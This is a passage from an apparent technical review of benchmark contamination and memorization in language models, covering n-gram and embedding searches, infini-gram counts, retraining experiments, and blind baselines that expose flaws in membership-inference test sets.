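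The contaminated questions may also be easier or harder than the rest. Brown and colleagues found that 29% of the questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, overlapped with GPT-3's training data. GPT-3's accuracy was three percentage points lower on the clean questions. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, had a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the contaminated questions were easier.

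The bias can also go the other way. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for the Instruct model. For grids of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. Larger puzzles are generally harder, so a model could score lower on the contaminated puzzles than on the clean ones even if the copies had helped. Comparing only puzzles of the same size would reduce this problem. Developers also need to search the data for every training stage, because a search of the midtraining data alone would miss these copies.

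Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the Instruct model's ZebraLogic score to rise from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. The evidence for this is weak, because the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, and they found no copies in that stage's data. Further general improvement could also explain the last 4.5 points.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3's training data

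N-gram searches miss reworded test questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it scored comparably to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They also found that 8 to 18% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, overlapped with two public training datasets. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a report on a machine-translated training dataset in 36 languages, warns that translated test questions can also escape a text search and still raise scores.

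Researchers use embeddings to find reworded questions. An embedding represents a whole text as a vector, and texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Yang and colleagues used it to check IronLLM's fine-tuning data, and a language model and then a person reviewed every pair with a similarity above 0.8. They searched the much larger pretraining data only for n-grams.

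The choice of limits is again a matter of judgement. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search that keeps pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, on the grounds that an exact search has already found anything closer. But a question with one changed word could have a similarity above 0.95 without being an exact copy. The developers also ran an eight-gram search, which would catch many of these cases, though not all short ones.

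Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to search 1% of Olmo 3's base training data and all the data for fine-tuning its Instruct model. For each test question, they took the 100 most similar training texts and had a language model judge whether any was a semantic duplicate, meaning a text with the same content. Every MBPP task had at least one, as did 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. They found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a program generates from logical outlines.

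These figures depend on how far one searches. Checking only the most similar text for each CodeForces problem lowered the share from 77.5% to 28.4%, and searching more than 1% of the base data would probably find more duplicates. But the definition of a duplicate is broad, and includes texts that cover only part of a problem or go beyond it. Because MBPP tasks are simple enough for beginners, many people must have written the same exercises independently. The 100% figure is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on such tasks, but not that anybody leaked the test.

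To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or reworded versions of half the questions in each benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves. This avoids most of the difficulty problem, because the researchers choose which questions the model trains on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Training material | Before | Half used for training | Other half |
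|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | reworded, level 3 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 21 points, so the model can't have gained much from remembering particular stories. It had learned something that works on any MuSR story, perhaps by imitating the worked solutions. This didn't help on True Detective, another benchmark of mysteries, where the model's score stayed within two points of the original 28.3%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. Comparing clean and contaminated questions wouldn't detect it, because the scores on the two halves are almost the same.

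The MBPP results look more like memorization. Fine-tuning on exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the half used for training and by only 2.4 on the other. Fine-tuning on reworded tasks raised scores on both halves by seven to nine points and on HumanEval, a different benchmark, by 11.7, so the model may have become better at programming in general. Small differences on MBPP mean little, though, because the two halves already differed by about six points before fine-tuning. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles had hardly any effect, and one combination of rewording methods lowered the score to about 28%.

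In these experiments the model trained on little besides benchmark material, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another experiment with a more realistic share of it. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP task, about 40% were duplicates, which implies roughly four duplicates per task in every 10,000 texts. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR stories, four for each of 125 originals.

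| Olmo 3 | MuSR score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.8% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 50.0% |
| After contaminated fine-tuning, 125 stories with duplicates | 66.4% |
| After contaminated fine-tuning, 125 other stories | 54.4% |

Compared with clean fine-tuning, the duplicates raised the score by 16.4 points on the stories they were based on. (The study reports 12 points in its text but 16.4 in its table.) The 4.4-point difference on the other stories amounts to five or six answers out of 125 and could be chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the score on the other stories was 1.6 points lower than after clean fine-tuning.

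A small amount of soft contamination can therefore considerably raise the score on the affected questions, but it is uncertain whether it also helps with other questions from the same benchmark. The contamination rate is also less realistic than it seems, because Spiesberger and colleagues took it from simple programming tasks and applied it to long stories that have no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

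### A model trained on reworded GPQA questions

In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, a German-English language model, disclosed that they had accidentally trained it on reworded test questions (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*). One of the training datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training splits of 25 benchmarks in both languages. It also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, including some from GPQA-Diamond, its hardest and most widely reported part.

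GPQA's creators published all its questions as one set, with no separate training split, and Hugging Face labels that set "train" by default. The program that built QA-base selected data by that label, so it included GPQA's questions. The same mistake affected three other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, BLiMP, a grammar test, and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Droste and colleagues had not reported scores for these three, but they warn others not to treat Soofi S's results on them as evidence of ability.

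The whole of QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training. During that phase, the model's GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise did not look suspicious, because scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on science and engineering questions from MMLU. Finding out how much of the 11.1-point rise came from contamination would require training the model again without the GPQA questions.

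People outside the project discovered the problem by reading the published dataset, and they might never have found it if the developers had kept the data secret. The developers have since removed the GPQA results and the affected questions, and they now check every dataset against a list of approved splits. They also plan to search future training data for n-grams from their tests. The list addresses the cause of this incident, but an n-gram search would probably miss many paraphrased questions if something similar happened again.

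Even without the mistake, QA-base would have affected scores, because it was meant to train the model on questions like those in the benchmarks. Droste and colleagues compare it to data that the developers of Olmo 3 and of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 used. Training splits exist for this purpose, so using them isn't cheating. But the MuSR results suggest that a higher score on one of these benchmarks may come from practice with its kind of question and may not carry over to other tests.

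### Verbatim completion without an n-gram match

A model can reproduce a text word for word even when an n-gram search finds no copy of it in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models, removed the training texts that the models could complete exactly, and trained new models from scratch on the remaining data. The new models could still complete many of the removed texts.

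Some of these texts had near-duplicates that the removal missed, because a few changed words can break up every long n-gram. In other cases the data contained only shorter pieces of the text. Some texts may also have followed a pattern that was easy to continue, such as a sequence of numbers. Lowering n would catch more near-duplicates, but it would also count many ordinary texts as part of the training data because they share common phrases with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single value of n works well for every text.

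They also fine-tuned models on altered versions of a text, made for example by cutting it into overlapping pieces shorter than n or replacing some of its tokens. None of the altered versions shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original, yet the models learned to complete the original exactly. A developer could deliberately do the same with benchmark questions and truthfully report that an n-gram search had found no contamination.

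## Predicting a model's answers from n-gram counts in its training data

An n-gram search shows whether a test question occurs in the training data, but a model can also recall an answer from documents that don't contain the question. For example, many web pages that aren't quizzes pair "Canberra" with "capital of Australia". To detect this kind of recall, researchers predict answers from n-gram counts in the training data and compare these predictions with the model's probabilities. If they agree closely, the model may be repeating the most frequent wording in its data.

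### How an infini-gram model works

An ordinary n-gram model needs a table of counts, which grows so quickly with n that most models stop at five. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the five-gram table alone would take 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids the table by using a suffix array, the same kind of index that speeds up contamination searches, to count phrases only when needed.

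Suppose a corpus consists of three texts: "the bus takes 3 hours", "the train takes 2 hours" and "a train takes 2 days". We number the 15 words in order and sort these positions alphabetically by the text that starts there. The last seven entries of the list are:

| Place in list | Position in corpus | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13 | takes 2 days |
| 10 | 8 | takes 2 hours |
| 11 | 3 | takes 3 hours |
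| 12 | 1 | the bus takes 3 hours |
| 13 | 6 | the train takes 2 hours |
| 14 | 12 | train takes 2 days |
| 15 | 7 | train takes 2 hours |

To continue "my train takes", the program first looks for the whole phrase, which never occurs, and then for "train takes". This phrase fills places 14 and 15, so it occurs twice. The next word is "2" both times, so the infini-gram model gives "2" a probability of 1. A two-gram model would look only at "takes", which fills places 9 to 11, and give "2" a probability of 2/3. For the word after "my train takes 2", the longest match is "train takes 2", and "days" and "hours" get 1/2 each. In general:

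P(next word) = count of (longest matching context + next word) / count of longest matching context

Unlike PPM, this model reserves no probability for words that have never followed the context. If the context occurs only once, the word that followed it gets a probability of 1 and every other word gets 0. A word with zero probability has an infinite code length, so Liu and colleagues measured how often the model predicted the right token instead of how well it compressed the text.

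### What infini-gram models predict well

Liu and colleagues took their counts from 360 billion tokens of the Pile and tested the infini-gram model on 50 held-out documents from each kind of text. They counted a prediction as right if the model assigned the actual next token a probability above 0.5. The infini-gram model was right for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a five-gram model. When it found a matching context of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time.

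Before the infini-gram model was tested, training documents that overlapped too much with the held-out ones were removed. This was necessary because the Pile contains many duplicates. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) found that 25% of held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set. Without the removal, the model could have copied those passages.

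The infini-gram model is good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" once the first few letters are there. It is poor at choosing the first token of a name, which often depends on facts mentioned much earlier in the text, where neural models can use them. But it was right for over 20% of the tokens to which Llama-2 gave very low probabilities, and for up to half of them when the matching context had only one known continuation. Mixing the two models' probabilities reduced perplexity by up to 73% compared with the neural model alone.

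Agreement on 47% of tokens doesn't mean that counts could answer 47% of test questions, because the matching contexts can be too short to include the information needed. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that about 89% of the matching contexts on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, were five tokens or shorter. The last five words of the train question are "long does the journey take", so an infini-gram model with a context of that length would not use either of the times.

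### How much models copy

Merrill and colleagues used n-gram novelty, the share of n-grams in a text that don't occur in the training data, to measure how much of a model's output is new. They compared text from Pythia-12B with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile's collection ended.

| Length of n-gram | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
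| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model produced more new short combinations than people did, but it also copied more long passages, many of them software licences and standard code. Larger models copied more than smaller ones. The way of choosing tokens also mattered, and only 69% of Pythia-12B's 10-grams were new when it always chose the most likely token.

Benchmark answers are often too short for this measure to reveal much, but n-gram frequency also affects the probabilities that models give to short strings. Pythia-12B had a lower loss on the last token of an n-gram when the n-gram was common in the training data. This could bias multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer labels. In the Pile, "a)" occurs about 25 million times and "d)" about 11 million times, so a model might favour "a)" whatever the question. Merrill and colleagues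 did not test this on a benchmark, but an evaluator could do so by changing the order of the options.

### Distributional memorization

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, introduced a measure for whole benchmarks called distributional memorization. For phrases in the right answers, they calculate one probability from corpus counts and another from the language model. The measure is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities, which compares only their order. For example, if the counts rank four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 from least to most likely and the model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. It would be 1 if the orders matched and −1 if they were reversed.

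They first took the counts from an infini-gram model. Because its matching contexts are usually too short to include the important part of the question, they also developed a version that pairs phrases from the question and the answer. An embedding model selects pairs with related meanings, such as "capital of Australia" and "Canberra". The probability of the answer phrase is then:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents that contain both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

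If "capital of Australia" occurs 10,000 times and 6,000 documents contain both that phrase and "Canberra", then "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.6. The two phrases can be far apart in a document, so this version can detect an association that an infini-gram model would miss.

Wang and colleagues applied both versions to Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. The results below are for phrase pairs. Word-for-word copies of the test questions are unlikely to explain them, because Wang and colleagues checked that the Pile shared no 8-grams or 14-grams with the tests.

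| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation | In larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | above 0.35 | higher |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | academic facts | above 0.25 | lower |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | calculation and logic | clearest for longer phrases | lower |
| WMT | translation | not significant | – |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | not significant | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorization for factual questions and on generalization for reasoning. The TriviaQA result supports the claim about factual questions. The GSM8K evidence for the claim about reasoning is weak, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model that neither memorizes nor reasons can also appear to generalize. Its probabilities for the right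 solutions may be unrelated to the n-gram counts because it can't solve the problems.

Larger models translated better into languages for which the Pile contained more matching phrase pairs, but the probabilities they assigned didn't follow the counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models transferred translation skills between languages. If so, performance can depend heavily on the amount of relevant training data even when the correlation between probabilities and counts doesn't indicate recall.

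As a second check, Wang and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents had reduced the loss on test answers. They compared the parameter changes that training on each document and on each test answer would cause. If the two changes are in the same direction, training on the document should help with the answer. The estimated effect was largest for TriviaQA and smallest for translation, and it was larger for documents containing both phrases of a pair than for those with only the answer phrase. These estimates agree with the correlations, but they cover only 50 documents per test example, and nobody retrained the models without those documents to confirm them.

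A model that correlates weakly with an infini-gram model may still be relying on recall. In the study by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, the correlation on TriviaQA rose early in training, peaked, and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving. TriviaQA mainly tests facts, so the later gains probably also came from memory, but of associations between words too far apart to appear in short matching contexts.

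Short n-grams also match larger models' predictions less closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the models' correlation with five-gram scores from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 for Pythia-70M to 0.44 for Pythia-2.8B. This is compatible with Merrill and colleagues' finding that larger models copy more. A model that reproduces a long passage can depart from five-gram counts at many points, because the passage's next word is often not the most common one after the previous four words.

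### Popular wording and benchmark accuracy

Counts can also help predict which test items a model will answer correctly. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) looked up every seven-gram of a test item in the model's training data, scored each from 1 to 10 by how common it was, and averaged the scores. In tests with two options, they compared the right option's score with the wrong one's. The four models they tested, two OLMo and two Pythia, generally did better when the right option had the more common wording. The difference in accuracy reached 20% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but was much smaller on grammar tests.

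They then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which were usually rarer than the original words. The table shows the accuracy of OLMo 7B.

| Test | Original | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 70.8% | 54.0% |
| PIQA (physical knowledge) | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 89.7% | 76.0% |

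Guessing on PIQA gives 50%, so the model lost half of its advantage over chance. Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that language models depend too much on familiar wording, but the grammar result suggests another explanation for part of the drop. Whether a verb agrees with its subject shouldn't depend on how common the words are, yet accuracy fell by almost 14 points, so some replacements may have produced awkward or incorrect sentences. When they had a language model check a sample, it judged that about 95% of the altered sentences kept their meaning. But a sentence can keep its meaning and still be harder to understand, even for people. A better control would replace words with equally common synonyms. If accuracy fell as much as before, rarity would not be the cause.

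Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the test items, first by checking whether a model could complete an item exactly from its first half, and then with loss-based membership inference. Neither measure predicted right answers better than assuming that the model is always right. The advantage of popular wording therefore doesn't seem to come from verbatim recall of the test.

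Even the frequencies of single words are related to scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a training corpus matches a benchmark by calculating the average code length of the benchmark's words under the corpus's word frequencies:

unigram cross-entropy = −Σ (frequency of word in benchmark) × log₂ (frequency of word in corpus)

If "photosynthesis" makes up one word in a million in one corpus and one in 100,000 in another, it takes 19.9 bits to encode under the first and 16.6 under the second, so a science test that uses the word often would have a lower cross-entropy with the second corpus. The measure ignores word order.

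Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four public corpora. Almost every word in the benchmarks occurred in all four corpora, but at different frequencies. The largest models were trained on only three of the corpora, and ranking those three by cross-entropy gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy on all eight benchmarks shown. Two rankings of three corpora would match by chance one time in six on each benchmark, and the corpora also differ in quality and subject, so this comparison can't show that word frequencies caused the differences in accuracy.

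In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues drew all the training data from one corpus, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They ranked its documents by how much each improved the match with seven target benchmarks, and kept the top 20%. They then trained models on 70 billion tokens of either these documents or a random sample of the corpus.

| Model size | Benchmarks | Random documents | Selected documents |
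|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | seven targets | 59.1% | 61.9% |
| 1.34 billion | four others | 42.6% | 43.4% |
| 3.33 billion | seven targets | 62.8% | 64.6% |
| 3.33 billion | four others | 44.9% | 45.6% |

The gains were larger on the target benchmarks. Contamination explains only a small part of the effect. On another corpus, DCLM, selection raised the target score by 4.1 points, and 3.4 points of the gain remained after the researchers removed documents that shared 13-grams with the tests.

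This experiment shows that choosing documents by their words can raise scores, but the gain may not come from familiar words alone, because documents that use a science test's vocabulary also tend to explain the science. The measure also failed to predict which corpus would lead to better scores on a grammar test, a mathematics test and a test in languages other than English.

### Tracing errors in written reasoning

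A model that writes out its reasoning may calculate some steps and recall others, so a single score for the final answer can hide the recall. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, calculate a score for each token. They take the model's 20 most likely candidates for that token and correlate their probabilities with corpus counts. They do this with three kinds of count:

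- The local score uses how often each candidate follows the words immediately before it.
- The mid-range score uses how often it occurs together with influential words from the model's earlier reasoning.
- The long-range score uses how often it occurs together with influential words from the question.

In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. It listed the items one by one, then wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The model may have chosen "5" because it often follows "appearing" in ordinary text.

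Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B on GSM8K problems, bare calculations, counting and the capitalization of book titles. They used one language model to find the first faulty step and another, GPT-4o, to mark the wrong tokens in it. On the original GSM8K problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of wrong tokens. This is limited evidence, because one of the three scores must be the highest even when all are low, and each would be the highest a third of the time by chance.

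The scores help locate errors. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random token. But a random token is a weak baseline for mathematics, where the wrong token is usually a number. Choosing a random number from the step would be just as easy and might work almost as well as using the scores.

A high score doesn't necessarily indicate an error. On familiar problems, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones, as expected if the model correctly recalled common equations. The pattern reversed when Li and colleagues made the problems less typical by using larger numbers, decimals or binary notation. These changes also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 82.0% to 25.6%, but they make the arithmetic harder as well as less familiar, so the drop can't be attributed to memorization alone.

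### Why a correlation is not enough

Facts that appear often in the training data may be easier for reasons other than recall. Suppose a model correctly answers more questions about Paris than about a small village. It may have memorized more sentences about Paris, but people also tend to ask simpler questions about famous places. And since widely repeated statements are often true, a model that worked out every answer could still give the answers that the counts predict.

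*NanoKnow* (2026) counted how many documents in a small model's training data supported the answer to each question. The model was more than twice as accurate when more than 50 documents supported the answer as when one to five did. As a control, the study also gave the model a passage to consult, and accuracy still generally rose with frequency. Because the model had less need to remember the answer in that test, part of the frequency effect may come from easier questions or more familiar vocabulary.

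Choosing a statistical rule after seeing the model's prediction can make the rule look more predictive than it is. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built rules that keep, ignore or replace with a wildcard each of the last few tokens, then predict the next token from the training-data counts for the resulting pattern. For each of a language model's predictions, Nguyen selected the rule that came closest. The selected rule had the same top choice as the model for 79% of predictions on children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Some of this agreement could be luck, because seven tokens of context give 378 distinct rules to choose from. Nguyen says the result describes the predictions but doesn't explain them, because it doesn't specify in advance which rule will apply.

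Token frequency doesn't fully determine what a model memorizes. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that models had memorized some sequences of rare tokens and failed to memorize some made of common ones.

### Changing the training data

A causal test changes the training data and measures how the answers change. For the train question, one could train two copies of a model, one on the original data and one on data in which other documents replace every document that links the two times to "2 hours 25 minutes". Both copies would then answer the original question and versions with other times. If the copy trained without those documents did worse only on the original question, the other copy probably relied on recall. If both did equally well on every version, they didn't need those documents.

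Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran tests of this kind on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. To save computation, they restarted training from a saved checkpoint and repeated only a short stretch of it. They selected facts the model had first learned during that stretch, such as the capital of France, and replaced the documents that mentioned both names in the fact, here "France" and "Paris". Accuracy on these facts fell, but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always chose the most common answer. Documents that mention both names therefore helped the model learn, but it could learn many of the facts without seeing such documents in that stretch.

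Replacing every document that mentioned either name removed the learning completely. This replaced 17 to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% in the first test. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either test, so the replacements hadn't made the model worse overall.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested questions from three benchmarks. They found related documents either with BM25, a search method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, or with embeddings. The table shows accuracy on questions that the models had learned during that stretch.

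| Model | Benchmark | Original data | Without BM25 matches | Without embedding matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Removing documents with matching words had the larger effect in every row, which supports using word counts to find relevant training data but doesn't show how the model used the documents. Removing textbook pages on electric circuits, for example, prevents a model from memorizing their sentences and also from learning the principles they explain. Distinguishing the two would also require new questions that rely on the same principles but have different answers.

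These results also come from early in training, and a finished model may have been trained on the same facts many more times. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results by chance even when they repeated training on identical data, so they ran each test three to five times.

Researchers can also add information during training. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a program inserted paraphrases of four texts into the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, regularly testing the model and adjusting how many paraphrases it added. The insertions totaled 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the data, so the model needed roughly 0.003% per text to learn the knowledge reliably. Because the researchers controlled the insertions, they knew how often the model had seen the information far more precisely than they could have by counting natural web pages.

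All of these methods require the training data, so they can't be used on closed models. Retraining also requires saved checkpoints and the order of the documents. Open data is becoming easier to use. In October 2026, *The COUNT* released n-gram counts for all of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. These counts can't replace the documents for every purpose, because they don't record whether a phrase from a question and a phrase from its answer occur in the same document.

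The counts also have to come from the corpus the model was trained on. Li, Chen and colleagues took their counts from Dolma 1.7, which they describe as OLMo 2's training data, but Nadkarni and colleagues name a different dataset, OLMo 2 Mix 1124. Common phrases probably have similar frequencies in both, but the counts for rare phrases could differ considerably, which would make some of the token scores wrong.

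## Using text-only classifiers to check contamination detectors

When a model's training data is secret, an evaluator can't search it or count its n-grams and has to rely on membership inference. Researchers usually test a detector on texts that were probably in the training data (members) and texts that probably weren't (non-members). If a blind baseline, which sees the texts but not the model, can also separate the two groups, the texts themselves differ, and the detector's success may come from that difference rather than from memorization.

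### How a blind baseline works

The usual blind baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs in a text and ignores the order. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, built one in four steps:

1. They took equal numbers of members and non-members and set aside 20% of the texts for testing.
2. They counted the words in the remaining texts, keeping only words that occur in at least 5% of them.
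3. They trained a random forest on these counts. It consists of 500 small decision trees, each of which applies at most two tests in a row, such as whether "2023" occurs in the text, and it combines their verdicts.
4. They scored the texts they had set aside and calculated the AUC, averaging over five runs.

The separate test texts are essential because a classifier could otherwise find word combinations that happen to occur only in the members, such as their exact text.

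A single word can be enough for a text-only classifier to separate members from non-members better than chance. Suppose "2023" occurs in 60 of 100 non-members and in none of the members. A rule that gives a lower score to any text containing "2023" ranks the member higher in 60% of member/non-member pairs and ties in the other 40%. Counting each tie as half, the rule reaches an AUC of 0.8 without using any information about the model.

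In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried two other methods. One extracts every date in a text and labels the text a member if all the dates fall before a threshold. The other finds short sequences that occur much more often in members than in non-members, and flags any new text that contains one. It suits evaluators who want to identify a few members with hardly any false alarms.

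### Results on published test sets

Das and colleagues compared blind baselines with the best published detector on eight test sets. The comparison uses AUC for some sets and, for others, the share of members found at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% or 5% of non-members.

| Test set | Measure | Best detector | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
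| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal preprints | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one | found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

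Three of the eight margins are small enough to be due to chance, but a blind baseline that only matches the detector still casts doubt on the detector's result.

The clearest case is WikiMIA, whose members come from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and whose non-members come from pages on events after the start of 2023. Checking the dates alone found 52.3% of the members, more than the best detector did. Meeus and colleagues' random forest had an AUC of at least 0.988, and the words it relied on most were years. The zlib ratio's scores of up to 0.720 on WikiMIA are therefore no evidence that it detects memorization.

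Part of the baseline's score on BookMIA came from character names, which it could use because its training and test portions included excerpts by the same authors. When Das and colleagues put each author's excerpts in only one portion, the baseline's AUC fell to 0.803, below the detector's 0.880 but still far above chance.

The researchers who built some of these test sets had tried to make the two groups alike. Meeus and others built the Gutenberg set in 2023, using only books first published between 1850 and 1910. Project Gutenberg had added the members to its online library before February 2019 and the non-members after that. In the meantime, it had changed the text it puts at the front of each book, including a link whose ending went from ".htm" to ".html". In their 2024 study, Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, but this lowered the random forest's AUC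 only from 0.997 to 0.889. The remaining differences included old spellings such as "mediæval", which were less common in the later additions.

LAION-MI has a different flaw. Its creators translated the non-members' captions into English and then chose a subset that was hard to tell from the members on average. But a few members' captions contain stray Russian letters or non-breaking spaces, which the translation program hardly ever produces. These characters are too rare to affect an average much, but they identify some members with almost no false positives.

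### Random splits

Both studies recommend separating members from non-members at random. The Pile allows this because its creators chose the held-out portion at random. Meeus and colleagues ran their random forest on such a split and on two versions of MIMIR, the benchmark that excludes non-members that overlap too much with the training data. The table shows the forest's AUC.

| Text | Random split | At most 80% of 13-grams shared | At most 20% of 7-grams shared |
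|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| Medical papers | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| GitHub code | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

With a random split, the forest does no better than guessing, as it should. The strict filter makes the groups easy to tell apart again. This supports the suspicion that filtering inflated the zlib ratio's scores on GitHub, since the forest comes fairly close to those scores without access to any language model.

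Meeus and colleagues then tested 11 published detectors on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using the milder filter and leaving out GitHub. On six kinds of text, every AUC was between 0.468 and 0.539. Five of the detectors were recent methods whose developers had reported better results than those of the older ones.

The detectors can work when a model has memorized more. In an earlier project, researchers planted artificial passages in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and held out others from the same generator as non-members. For passages that occurred 1,000 times in the training data, comparing the model's loss with that of Llama-2 gave an AUC of 0.704, against 0.543 for the random forest. For passages repeated ten times, the same comparison gave 0.542. Most test questions probably occur far fewer than 1,000 times.

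The Pile is too small for training today's largest models. Das and colleagues suggest DataComp-LM instead. Its developers drew training text at random from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered the text before training, so an evaluator has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

Most commercial models have no random split, so Meeus and colleagues propose comparing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. For scientific preprints from February and March 2023, this reduced the forest's AUC from 0.690 to 0.534, and the detectors also scored close to chance. The method requires a known cutoff and a source that publishes a lot every month. Texts only a month apart can still differ. Das and colleagues found that preprints from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month,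 or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference whose submissions were due that month.

### Newer test sets

More than a year after these warnings, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) checked more recent test sets in *FiMMIA*, including several for models that process images as well as text. They trained a small classifier on simple features of each text or image, again without querying any model. The table shows the AUCs.

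| Test set | Best detector | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA text, 32 tokens | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| VL-MIA text, 64 tokens | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA photographs (Flickr) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA images (DALL-E) | 0.840 | 0.999 |

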